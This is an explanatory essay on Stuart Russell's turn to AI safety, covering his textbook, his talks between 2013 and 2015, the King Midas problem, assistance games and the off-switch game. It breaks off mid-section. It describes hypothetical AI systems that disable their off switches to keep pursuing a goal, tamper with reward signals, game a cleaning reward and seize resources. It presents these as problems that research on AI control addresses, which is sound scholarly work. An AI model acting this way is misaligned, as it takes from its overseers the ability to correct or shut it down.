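# Stuart Russell's turn to AI safety and his advocacy among AI researchers

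## Who is Stuart Russell, and how did AI researchers view long-term risk before 2013?

Stuart Russell (born 1962) is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's dominant textbook. Since about 2013 he has also argued, first to colleagues and later to the public and governments, that machines more capable than people could escape human control. Others had made similar arguments for decades, but few had his standing among AI researchers. His change of mind is therefore a useful case for studying how a fringe concern gains attention from mainstream researchers.

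### A career spent on rational decisions

Russell studied physics at Oxford and computer science at Stanford, then joined the Berkeley faculty in 1986. Much of his research asks how a machine should decide what to do. The usual starting point is an objective, which theorists often write as a utility function: a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. A rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility:

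EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

Here *a* is an action, the sum runs over the possible outcomes *s*, P(s | a) is the probability of *s* if the agent takes action *a*, and U(s) is the utility of *s*. The formula doesn't specify where U comes from, but usually the people who build the machine supply it.

No real machine can work through that sum for every option. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Stuart Russell*, Russell explained that the tree of possible moves in a board game has more branches than the universe has atoms, and that good players, human or machine, look at only a tiny part of it. He calls choosing the right part metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, and much of his early work at Berkeley was on it. Metareasoning is part of the study of bounded rationality, which is about how to decide well with limited time and computing power.

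He also worked on machine learning. In reinforcement learning, designers decide what earns a numerical reward, and the machine learns by trial and error to collect more of it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches an agent behave and infers what reward the agent seems to be pursuing. For example, a program that watched someone drive might work out how much comfort the driver will give up for speed. The Royal Society's profile, *Professor Stuart Russell OBE FRS*, lists inverse reinforcement learning among his main contributions, alongside bounded rationality and combining probability with logic.

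Russell received a Presidential Young Investigator Award from the US National Science Foundation in 1990, and in 1995 he shared the Computers and Thought Award, the leading international prize for AI researchers under 35. Edge's profile *Stuart Russell* also lists the Forsythe Memorial Lectures at Stanford in 1998, a 2005 teaching award from the Association for Computing Machinery, and fellowships of three learned societies. From 2012 to 2014 he held a visiting chair in Paris.

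The textbook did more for Russell's reputation than any prize. The first edition, published in 1995, ran to 932 pages and presented the whole subject as the design of "intelligent agents", programs that perceive their surroundings and act on them. By October 2013, 1,200 universities were using the book and it was the 22nd most-cited publication in computer science, according to *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small California non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The Royal Society has more recently put the number of universities at over 1,500, in 135 countries. When Russell later warned about AI, other researchers could hardly say that he did not know the subject.

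### The question at the back of the book

Russell and Norvig titled the last section of the 1995 edition "What If We Do Succeed?" Success meant human-level AI or superhuman AI, which makes better decisions than people on most real-world matters. In *Human Compatible* (2019), his book for general readers, Russell traces the question to David Lodge's novel *Small World*, which he read after moving to Berkeley. In the novel, a young literary theorist asks a panel of eminent rivals what would follow if everyone agreed with them, and they are caught off guard because none of them has thought about it. Russell realized that one could ask the leaders of AI much the same question.

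The slides of a later talk by Russell, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, include two passages that seem to come from this closing section. The first is the Lodge anecdote, followed by the remark that intelligent computers are plainly more useful than unintelligent ones, "so why worry?" The second, which ends "Something to think about, anyway," concerns the futurists Edward Fredkin and Hans Moravec, who had suggested that humanity's survival might matter less once it had created a higher intelligence.

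That is far from alarm, and it fits how Russell later described his view at the time. He recalls in *Human Compatible* that the section raised good and bad outcomes and came to no firm conclusion. In *Defining Intelligence*, a piece for Edge, he remembers the picture in 1994 as "fairly balanced". Russell had made up his mind by the time he gave these accounts, but the section's text supports them. Few students may have read it, since it was the final section of a book too long to teach in a single semester.

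In the late 1990s Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away thinking that most people in the field did not want to dwell on the long-run effects of major advances in AI. The evidence for this is thin, because it is his impression some fifteen years later, as summarized in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014*. The charity evaluator compiled these notes while looking into the social effects of AI research. According to the same notes, other workshops on human-level AI had discussed whether it was feasible but not how widely its consequences might vary.

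Russell and Norvig opened the *Philosophical Foundations* chapter of their textbook's second edition, published in 2003, by writing that most AI researchers assume machines can act intelligently and do not care whether a working program "really" thinks. They added, in one sentence, that every AI researcher ought to care about the ethical implications of the work. Russell's own research at the time was mostly on other subjects. One of his larger projects was a new monitoring system for the treaty that bans nuclear tests.

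### Who was worried

The worry dates back to at least 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any human at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is one of those tasks, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Russell and others now use the term "control problem" for the question of how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves.

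In the 2000s, most of the people warning about long-term AI risk worked outside university computer science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher at MIRI, coined the term "Friendly AI" for a machine that reliably acts for people's benefit, and tried to describe how to design one in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky, discussed how to keep AI safe as it nears human intelligence and when a machine might itself deserve moral concern. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently advanced system with a goal would try to protect itself and gather resources unless its designers took steps to prevent it.

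According to GiveWell's notes, Russell described the people who worried about long-term AI risk in earlier years as science-fiction writers and a fringe of the AI community, "usually lacking strong technical credentials". In *Human Compatible* he calls those who had begun to worry by 2010 "mostly outsiders". The best-known writer on machine superintelligence was Ray Kurzweil, who promised a "technological singularity" and something close to utopia. Researchers who disliked that kind of prophecy had little reason to read the pessimistic version more carefully.

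"Outsiders" is a fair description of the people campaigning in those years, but it fits the history of the idea less well. Good was a distinguished statistician, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had offered his own example of a machine that does enormous damage in pursuit of a harmless goal. However, nobody with a senior post in AI had made the worry a main concern.

### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

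The field's leaders looked at long-term risk once before Russell took it up in earnest. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, set up a panel on long-term AI futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel to report on "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". The participant list in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* has 25 names, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Thomas Dietterich, but not Russell.

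The panel met at Asilomar, California, at the end of February 2009, after months of discussion by email and telephone. Its chairs published an interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). One of three subgroups dealt with fears about where AI might lead, which the chairs traced to lay people, science fiction and futurists. The panel was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were, explain their own "overall comfort", and turn attention back to nearer problems. The other two subgroups took up some of those problems: privacy, malicious software that learns, legal liability for decisions by autonomous systems, and machines that imitate emotion.

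The panel's members still agreed that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, so as to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some wanted a more precise definition of "intelligence explosion" because they thought it would help researchers assess how likely one was and what risks it carried.

Russell gave a shorter version in 2014. According to GiveWell's record, he said the panel's "primary conclusion" was that the technology was too far off to be a present concern. His summary conveys the practical conclusion and has some support in what Horvitz and Selman wrote. They contrasted their meeting with the one at Asilomar in 1975, when molecular biologists urgently had to deal with new ways of altering genes, and noted that AI scientists found their own field's progress rather disappointingly slow. But the panel's stated reason for reassurance was low likelihood,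 and Russell's summary also omits the call for research.

The two grounds for waiting have to be answered differently. If the only reason to wait is that superhuman AI is distant, faster progress is enough to remove it. Russell argued this in the same conversation, saying that the case for delay was weaker than it had been five or ten years before because many parts of AI had sped up. But someone who thinks loss of control is improbable even with very capable machines could agree that progress is faster and still favor waiting. To persuade that person, Russell would need to explain why control might fail.

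### The third edition

The third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, dated 2010, followed the panel's interim report within months, and it cited the outsiders. The first chapter mentions Friendly AI, with references to Yudkowsky and Omohundro, and chapter 26 returns to it in a section on the ethics and risks of developing AI. That section lists six risks. Five of them, such as lost jobs and lost accountability, get a paragraph or two each. The sixth, that success in AI might mean the end of the human race, gets three and a half pages, from which MIRI reproduced long extracts.

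They ask whether AI is any more dangerous than ordinary software, and they find three possible sources of danger:

- The system may misjudge the state of the world. A missile defence system might detect an attack that is not happening and launch a counterattack.
- Its utility function may be wrong. A machine told to minimise human suffering could find that people manage to suffer even in paradise, and conclude that the best course is to have no people.
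- Its learning may turn it into something its designers did not intend. Russell and Norvig call this the most serious of the three and the only one unique to AI, and here they bring in Good's intelligence explosion.

Russell and Norvig cite Yudkowsky's view that designers should build in friendliness from the start, while accepting that their designs may have flaws and that the machine will change as it learns. They argue that a very powerful machine built in 1800 and fixed with the morals of its day would now be fighting to bring back slavery and take the vote from women. But a machine free to revise its values might notice that people think it moral to kill annoying insects, partly because insect brains are so primitive, and decide that it may treat humans the same way because their brains are primitive compared with its own. They also cite Omohundro's suggestion that even a chess program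 could endanger society, and Minsky's example of a program that seizes the Earth's resources to build supercomputers to solve the Riemann hypothesis. They conclude that a program able to learn and alter itself needs safeguards, however modest its task.

Outsiders welcomed the passage. In a comment on *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a post on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, one reader called it the biggest gain in legitimacy for Friendly AI that they could think of. Another thought that Russell and Norvig had misread Yudkowsky by describing the challenge as one of "mechanism design", the branch of economics that devises rules for many self-interested parties, and of "checks and balances". A third replied that an introductory textbook may simplify. These comments are not evidence of what AI researchers thought. The passage was in the second-to-last chapter, and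 researchers could use the book for years without reading it.

Russell soon changed his emphasis. In 2010 he and Norvig considered a machine that learns to behave badly a more serious risk than one with a badly chosen utility function. In his slides for *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he instead described the danger of better AI as a system that is extremely good at achieving something other than what people really want.

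## What changed his mind between 2013 and 2015?

Russell dates the change to 2013. At the start of *Human Compatible*, he writes that by then he had become convinced that the risk from superhuman AI belonged in the mainstream of his field and was "possibly the most important question facing humanity". He wrote this six years later and did not say what had convinced him. The evidence for the events around the change comes partly from his memory and partly from documents of the time.

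| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2014 | Visiting chair in Paris | Biographical profiles |
| By 2013 | Russell becomes convinced that the risk is a mainstream question | His book of 2019 |
| November 2013 | Talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery | His book of 2019 |
| Probably early 2014 | Idea on the Paris Metro | Interviews he gave years later |
| 28 February 2014 | Conversation with GiveWell | Notes of the conversation |
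| April 2014 | Article on the film *Transcendence* | The article |
| November 2014 | "Of Myths and Moonshine", a reply on Edge | The reply |
| March 2015 | Interview with Quanta Magazine | The interview |

### The talk in Dulwich

The Dulwich Picture Gallery is an art museum in south London, and most of Russell's listeners there were retired people with no scientific training. He thought it a good place to try out his ideas in public for the first time. After explaining what AI was, he offered five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future:

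1. Everyone dies, perhaps because of an asteroid, a pandemic or a climate disaster.
2. Medicine defeats ageing and everyone lives forever.
3. People learn to travel faster than light and conquer the universe.
4. A superior alien civilization pays a visit.
5. People build superintelligent AI.

Russell chose the fifth, superintelligent AI, because it could help people avoid physical catastrophes and could also deliver eternal life and faster-than-light travel, if either is possible. He compared its arrival to that of the aliens, but said it was far more likely and people had some say in it. He then asked the audience to imagine that the aliens had sent a message saying they would land in thirty to fifty years. He suggested there would be pandemonium, yet the response to the prospect of superintelligent AI had been "underwhelming". In a later talk he turned this into a spoof email exchange in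 which the United Nations answers the aliens with an out-of-office reply.

As Russell retells it, the talk was mainly about how much was at stake. A machine that could cure ageing would matter enormously, but that does not make it dangerous. The comparison with aliens suggested danger because it encouraged the audience to assume that the more capable party would decide what happened next.

### What he told GiveWell

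Three months later, on 28 February 2014, Russell gave his reasons in more detail in a conversation with GiveWell. By then he was on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to human survival. According to GiveWell's notes, he cited financial pressure as well as faster progress. He said that a company or a single researcher could gain billions of dollars from a marginal improvement in an algorithm, and that this pressure would grow as more industries came to use AI. He expected a race like the one over nuclear weapons, with regulators struggling to keep up.

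Russell thought the effects of powerful AI would probably be good on balance but could vary enormously. He stressed the difficulty of telling a machine what counts as good. Nobody knew how to write a utility function that would rule out unacceptable decisions. Training the machine by reinforcement learning does not avoid the problem, because someone still has to define when it gets a reward. Russell cited Bostrom's "paperclip argument", in which a machine with the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and said it applied to both methods. The only ready model for teaching an intelligent system to behave sensibly among people was raising children, which he called far from perfect.

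He also distinguished machines that act from "theorem-provers", which only judge whether a statement is true. A very powerful theorem-prover might check whether the design of an acting machine was safe, but someone would first have to define a safe design formally, and experts disagreed about whether anyone could.

Russell wanted a technical framework that researchers could work in. He suggested a retreat of one or two weeks for about a dozen researchers, followed by a few years of work to publish the framework and get some useful results. He thought American government science funders were unlikely to pay for a full research programme before then.

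### The article on *Transcendence*

In April 2014 Russell was at a conference in Iceland when National Public Radio called to interview him about *Transcendence*, a film that had just opened in the United States. He had not seen it because he was living in Paris, where it would not open until June. On his way home he stopped in Boston for a Defense Department meeting and took a taxi from the airport to the nearest cinema showing the film. He sat in the second row and shrank down in his seat when activists who feared superintelligent AI shot a Berkeley professor of AI, played by Johnny Depp.

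Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, wrote an article about the film, which the *Huffington Post* ran on 19 April. The *Independent* carried it on 1 May with Hawking's name in the headline. The four wrote in *Stephen Hawking* (2014) that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction might be "potentially our worst mistake in history".

Hawking and colleagues pointed to self-driving cars, a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and digital assistants such as Siri as signs of an arms race in information technology. They worried about autonomous weapons in the near term and about jobs and incomes in the medium term. They wrote that AI's "long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all", and complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the question outside four non-profit institutes, among them CSER and MIRI.

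The article includes the line about the biggest event in human history and the comparison with aliens, though here humanity replies that it will leave the lights on. This gives some support to Russell's memory of Dulwich, since he was using the same material within five months of the talk. The four argued that no physical law prevents machines from outdoing the human brain and that Good's intelligence explosion was possible, but they did not explain why a very capable machine would do something people did not want. A member of the AAAI panel who thought loss of control unlikely would have found little in the article to answer.

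Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that after the article appeared, he was "publicly committed" to the view that his own field might endanger his own species.

### "Of Myths and Moonshine"

He gave the missing explanation that November, in an argument on Edge, the online forum run by the literary agent John Brockman. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier started the argument in response to news reports of warnings by Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) objected to a quasi-religious story in which algorithms become a new form of life, though not to the algorithms themselves. He thought the story led to overpromising and hid the work of the people whose data the systems depend on. He also thought it drew attention to the wrong danger. If small drones start killing people, he argued, the problem is the drones, and it hardly matters whether teenagers or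 an algorithm control them. Brockman invited comments of up to 500 words, and eighteen people sent them, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Russell.

Russell took his title from the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard, another physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street. Brooks had suggested that superintelligent machines were centuries away, and Russell replied that a breakthrough can sometimes come within hours of an expert calling it impossible. The example shows that a leading authority's confidence is weak evidence about timing, though one well-chosen case cannot show how often such breakthroughs happen.

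He conceded that many arguments for worrying about AI were bad, especially those that extrapolated the growth of computing power or assumed that machines would spontaneously become conscious and evil. His real concern was a machine that is very good at maximizing the utility function people have given it. That function might not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. And, as Omohundro had argued, any sufficiently capable system will try to protect itself and gather resources. Researchers call these instrumental goals because they are useful for almost any final goal.

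Russell put the first problem in mathematical terms. Suppose a system chooses values for *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. The system will often push the others to extreme values. For a simple illustration, imagine a machine that divides ten units of water between a factory and a town:

x + y = 10

Here *x* is the factory's share of the water and *y* is the town's. If the objective counts only the factory's output, and output rises with *x*, the best solution is x = 10 and y = 0. The machine leaves the town without water, though without any ill will, since its objective has no term for the town. If the two had separate supplies instead of competing for the same water, the machine would have no reason to touch the town's. But a more capable machine can find more ways to turn one thing into another, so fewer things are out of its reach.

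This argument let Russell answer someone who accepted that AI was speeding up but doubted that people would lose control of it. He asked only for "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of catastrophe. That is enough to justify research but would be a weak reason to stop anything, and in 2014 he did not want to stop anything. He wrote that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, and he thought such regulation would be infeasible and misdirected.

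He proposed that the field change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He called this the value alignment problem and compared it to containment in nuclear fusion, which is an ordinary part of fusion research. In *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a notice dated 8 December, CSER highlighted this advice to rethink the field's aims.

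### The idea on the Metro

In later interviews Russell has told a more personal story about these years. While living in Paris he joined a choir, and one evening, on the Metro to a rehearsal, he was listening to the piece he was about to practise, *Agnus Dei*, Samuel Barber's choral arrangement of his own *Adagio for Strings*. According to *Will AI rule the world?*, de Quetteville's profile for the *Daily Telegraph*, the music made Russell think about what matters in human experience. It occurred to him that if AI has a purpose, it is to improve the overall quality of that experience, and that AI has no knowledge of what that quality is. He says the idea came in a flash and he "tucked it away".

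*AI and Uncertainty*, a *Skeptic* magazine article based partly on a video call with Russell in autumn 2022, gives a fuller account. In it, Russell says a key part of the epiphany was realizing that a machine's uncertainty about what people want is permanent. Machines with uncertain objectives later became the centre of his technical work.

The accounts differ on the date of the journey. *Skeptic* gives a winter evening in 2014. The *Telegraph* profile says "nearly 10 years ago". It came out after *Human Compatible*, while General Sir Nick Carter was still head of the British armed forces, a post he left in November 2021. Read literally, the phrase puts the journey between 2010 and 2012, mostly before the Paris chair began, so it is probably imprecise. TeamDay's online summary of a much later interview, The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), gives 2013.

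Early 2014 seems the best estimate, because it matches the only account that gives both a season and a year, and Russell was still living in Paris that April. A date in 2013 is also possible.

If the Metro journey was in early 2014, it came after Dulwich and cannot have caused the worry Russell described there. Even if it was earlier, the idea he reports is about what AI is for, and is closer to a remedy than a warning. When he recounts these months at the start of *Human Compatible*, he goes from Dulwich to Iceland without mentioning the Metro.

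He may also have needed more time to work out the idea than the fuller version implies. In GiveWell's notes from February 2014, bringing up children is the closest thing to a solution. In November he wanted machines aligned with human values, and the following March he expected designers to "build in these value functions". He acknowledged then that a machine might never understand some of what people value, but he did not propose permanent uncertainty as a design principle. GiveWell's notes are a summary and the March interview is condensed, so he may have said more than they contain. Still, these documents fit better with an insight that he set aside and developed later than with one that was complete from the start.

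### Which causes fit the dates?

Faster progress in AI is the best-supported explanation, because Russell gave it as a reason both then and later. In the Edge reply he wrote that commercial investment had overtaken academic research, and that senior researchers were noticeably more optimistic than a few years before and correspondingly more concerned. In *Human Compatible* he dates the turn to about 2011, when deep learning, which trains large networks of simple artificial neurons on many examples, began to bring dramatic gains in speech recognition, object recognition and translation.

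He told a similar story in a podcast interview, Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*. Between 2010 and 2012, he said, researchers saw that networks designed for images could far outperform earlier methods but took weeks to train, so the researchers built faster hardware for them. By the time of the interview he doubted some of the results, because researchers at MIT had found image systems that could name an object from the border of the picture alone. But the gains were new in 2013, when they could have changed his mind.

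Progress in AI explains when Russell became worried better than it explains why. Thousands of AI researchers saw the same results, and most did not conclude that their field might end badly. Russell also had an argument about objectives, which he had been piecing together for years. In 2010, he and Norvig had already cited Omohundro and Yudkowsky in their textbook. He later described the process as gradual. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said that "the community" had refined its arguments over the previous few years. The most convincing one, he said, concerned a machine that is extremely good at optimizing a utility function that "isn't quite right".

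Bostrom was part of that community, and Russell was using the paperclip argument by February 2014. Bostrom's best-known book, *Superintelligence*, came out that summer, too late to have convinced Russell in 2013, though Bostrom's earlier papers might have helped. The book brought the subject to a wider public, and Brockman named it as one of the reasons for the debate on Edge.

The system that DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built to play Atari video games also came slightly too late to be what first worried Russell. DeepMind first described it in December 2013, a month after the Dulwich talk, and published the full results in *Nature* in February 2015. The system received only the images on the screen and the goal of raising the score, and within hours it played many of the games better than people. "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed," Russell told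 Quanta Magazine that March. He also pointed out that it failed at games that call for long plans, because it worked only in single movements of the controls, not in larger steps such as "unlock the door". He thought that if researchers solved two or three problems of that kind, there might be no major obstacle left before human-level AI. The Atari system probably made the matter feel more pressing to him.

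CSER's influence is harder to judge. Russell was on its board by February 2014, but no document shows that anyone there persuaded him, and he may have joined because he was already worried. He told GiveWell that the centre was trying to turn abstract theorizing about risk into real technical inquiry, which he also wanted.

CSER gave him allies and an audience. When the *Transcendence* article appeared, the University of Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the centre's advisory board, so Wilczek was the only author who did not. The centre also hosted a public lecture by Russell in Cambridge in May 2015. *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015) reports that he used it to discuss research problems such as containment and value alignment and to correct common misconceptions about the risks.

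### Was it a conversion?

There is little sign that Russell gave up one belief for its opposite between 2013 and 2015. He had asked in 1995 what would happen if AI succeeded, and in the late 1990s he had run a workshop on the long view. The writer Calum Chace, who heard the Cambridge lecture, says in *Professor Stuart Russell's talk* that Russell had thought about the question for more than twenty years. Quanta's interviewer wrote that rapid advances had given his "longstanding concerns heightened urgency". Russell told de Quetteville that the idea of a danger from AI had not greatly shocked him, since he had read a lot of science fiction as a child.

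His research changed more than his beliefs did. For most of his career, he had treated the risk from AI as a topic for the back of the textbook. By March 2015 he had drafted an open letter on the aims of AI research, and he told Quanta that "the question I'm working on right now" was how a machine could acquire a rough version of human values.

Russell already had a method to build on, inverse reinforcement learning, which he had helped to develop long before he saw it as a way to make AI safe. He said that a household robot that watched its owner make coffee and then look happy should learn that the owner values coffee in the morning.

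Russell's November 2014 reply on Edge is the best evidence for calling his change of mind a conversion. In it, he told his colleagues that making better decisions, whatever the objective, was the wrong goal. That had been the mainstream goal of AI research, and his textbook with Peter Norvig had taught it to students since 1995.

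## What does he say is wrong with AI, and does his remedy work?

Russell's case against the way researchers build AI begins with a definition from his own textbook, which he repeated to the writer Martin Ford in the interview *Stuart J. Russell*. Under this definition, an entity is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives, whether or not those objectives are good. In practice, researchers write down an objective and build a machine to pursue it.

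Russell calls this the standard model. In *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay for *Daedalus*, he describes it as designing systems to optimize "a fixed, known objective", and writes that AI has worked this way since it began. In slides from a 2019 talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he compares AI in this respect to control theory, economics, operations research and statistics. He also proposes replacing the textbook definition with one that calls machines beneficial to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve *our* objectives.

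### King Midas

The standard model worked well while machines could do very little. In October 2026 Russell gave the example of a robot that can only move around a laboratory, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). Someone who tells the robot to go to the lift, or to fetch a visitor, can foresee most of what it might do. This is no longer true when a machine has many more ways to act and its mistakes do real damage.

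Russell calls this the King Midas problem. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he lost his food, drink and family because he got exactly what he asked for. In *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016), Russell says that a request is only "evidence for what we really want". On that view, a sensible robot would have asked Midas whether he wanted his family turned to gold too.

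Smaller cases follow the same pattern. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, repeats an example from the textbook's third edition of a vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. Russell also told Quanta Magazine about a hypothetical household robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and puts the cat in the oven.

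An obvious response is to write a better objective. Russell thinks this will always fall short, because nobody can list every goal and exception and give each the right weight, as Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports. In the earlier example of a factory and a town that share ten units of water, the machine left the town dry because its objective did not mention the town. Suppose the designers now add the town but weight the factory's water slightly too heavily:

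U = 1.1x + y, where x + y = 10

Each unit moved from the town to the factory still raises the total by 0.1, so the best solution is still x = 10 and y = 0. To get a sensible answer, the designers would have to specify that a town's first unit of water matters far more than its tenth. They would have to do the same for everything else the machine could affect.

### Coffee and gorillas

Russell argues that a wrong objective is more than a nuisance because the machine may have a reason to stop people from switching it off and trying again. He sums this up in his best-known line, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot's only objective is to deliver coffee. If someone might switch it off on the way, disabling the switch makes the coffee more likely to arrive, and nothing in the objective counts against doing so. The robot needs no fear of death or survival instinct, because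 protecting itself is an instrumental goal, a means of delivering the coffee.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell also describes a "gorilla problem". People are more intelligent than gorillas, and the gorillas' future now depends on what people decide. If people create something more intelligent than themselves, they may end up in the gorillas' position. The comparison conveys the stakes, but it is weak evidence about machines because people choose what their machines pursue, and gorillas had no such say in what humans would want. Russell needs the Midas argument to explain why people might choose badly.

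### What he borrowed and what he added

Most of these ideas came from other people. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Omohundro supplied the argument about instrumental goals, Bostrom the paperclip machine, and Yudkowsky the idea that designers should build in friendliness from the start. In 2015 Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and two colleagues described the problem of designing a machine that lets people correct it or shut it down, which they called corrigibility.

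Russell's first addition was to treat the fault as a problem in computer science. In a short essay for Edge, he wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". He complained that when a system did something foolish, his colleagues would call its decisions excellent and blame only the utility function, which they treated as someone else's responsibility. Because he made the problem part of the field's own theory, an AI researcher could work on it without first accepting any forecast about superhuman AI.

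Soares and colleagues had started with a machine that has a fixed utility function and looked for a way to add an off switch. The best they found was a machine indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Russell and his Berkeley colleagues instead gave the machine a reason to leave the switch alone, by making it uncertain about exactly what people want.

### Three principles

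Russell condenses the remedy into three principles for designing a machine:

1. Its only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its information about them comes from human behaviour.

The first principle rules out any goal of the machine's own, including survival. The second gives it a reason to ask before acting, and the third specifies where the answers come from. An earlier set of slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, uses "values" where the 2019 version uses "preferences". The later word is more modest because it implies that the machine should find out what people want, without suggesting that it should adopt a moral outlook.

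Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the Midas problem calls for uncertainty. If people cannot state their objectives fully and correctly, a machine that works for them has to be unsure what those objectives are. In the Edge essay, he had similarly proposed giving machines "very broad priors" about human values and making them averse to risk. A prior is what a machine believes before it sees evidence. A machine with a broad prior would hold long conversations with people, and study their literature and history, before doing anything serious.

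Russell calls the result provably beneficial AI, and he means "provably" in the mathematical sense. The slides describe a plan to define a formal problem, assume that the machine can solve it arbitrarily well, and prove that a person is better off with the machine than without it. Researchers would then gradually make the assumptions more realistic. He told Quanta Magazine that engineers can do something like this for air traffic control. They assume that aircraft accelerate only within certain limits and prove that none will collide, and the proof holds for real aircraft that stay within those limits. He also admitted that some guarantees might be impossible to prove for a machine that can rewrite its own program.

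### From watching to helping

The third principle relies on something like inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Russell defined formally in 2000. But many reward functions fit any given behaviour, including one that scores every outcome as zero, which makes whatever a person does optimal. The early algorithms picked one by a rule of thumb.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two further flaws in using the method for value alignment. First, a robot that copies its owner's reward function will try to get coffee for itself, though this is easily fixed by making its objective the owner's reward. Second, the method assumes that the owner behaves as if nobody were watching, which is harder to fix. An owner who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot less than one who explains the steps, points out where the spare coffee is, and lets the robot try.

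Their solution was to treat the person and the robot as partners in a game. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now usually call it an assistance game. A group led by Alan Fern had published a similar model in 2014, but treated the person as part of the robot's surroundings. Formally, the game is

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
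- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability that their actions take the world from state s to state s′.
- Θ is the set of things the human might want. Each member θ fixes a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).
- P₀ is the probability distribution over the starting state and θ.
- γ is a number from 0 to 1 that discounts later rewards.

At the start, chance picks a state and a value of θ, and only the human sees θ. In every round both players see the state, choose their actions and observe each other's choice. Both receive the same reward, and the best pair of strategies maximizes the expected total:

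E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

This setup includes all three principles, since the robot's payoff is the human's reward, the robot does not know θ, and it learns about θ from what the human does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example with paperclips and staples. A person makes two items, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.51, she slightly prefers paperclips. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that started with every value of θ equally likely then concludes that she probably prefers paperclips by a wide margin, so it makes 90, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her turn is worth only 1.00, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The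 paper proves more generally that doing what an expert would do when working alone is often not the best way to teach a robot.

The model also changes what a reward signal means. A reinforcement learner that can reach the mechanism behind its rewards has an incentive to take control of it and give itself reward. In the slides of *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell treats the signal as a human action that carries information about the true reward. A machine gains nothing by tampering with the signal, because doing so only destroys its evidence about that reward.

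### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to shutting a machine down. A robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling its switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for a person to allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the person but is unsure how good the action is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the set-up in standard game-theoretic terms, with chance picking the action's value and only the human learning it.

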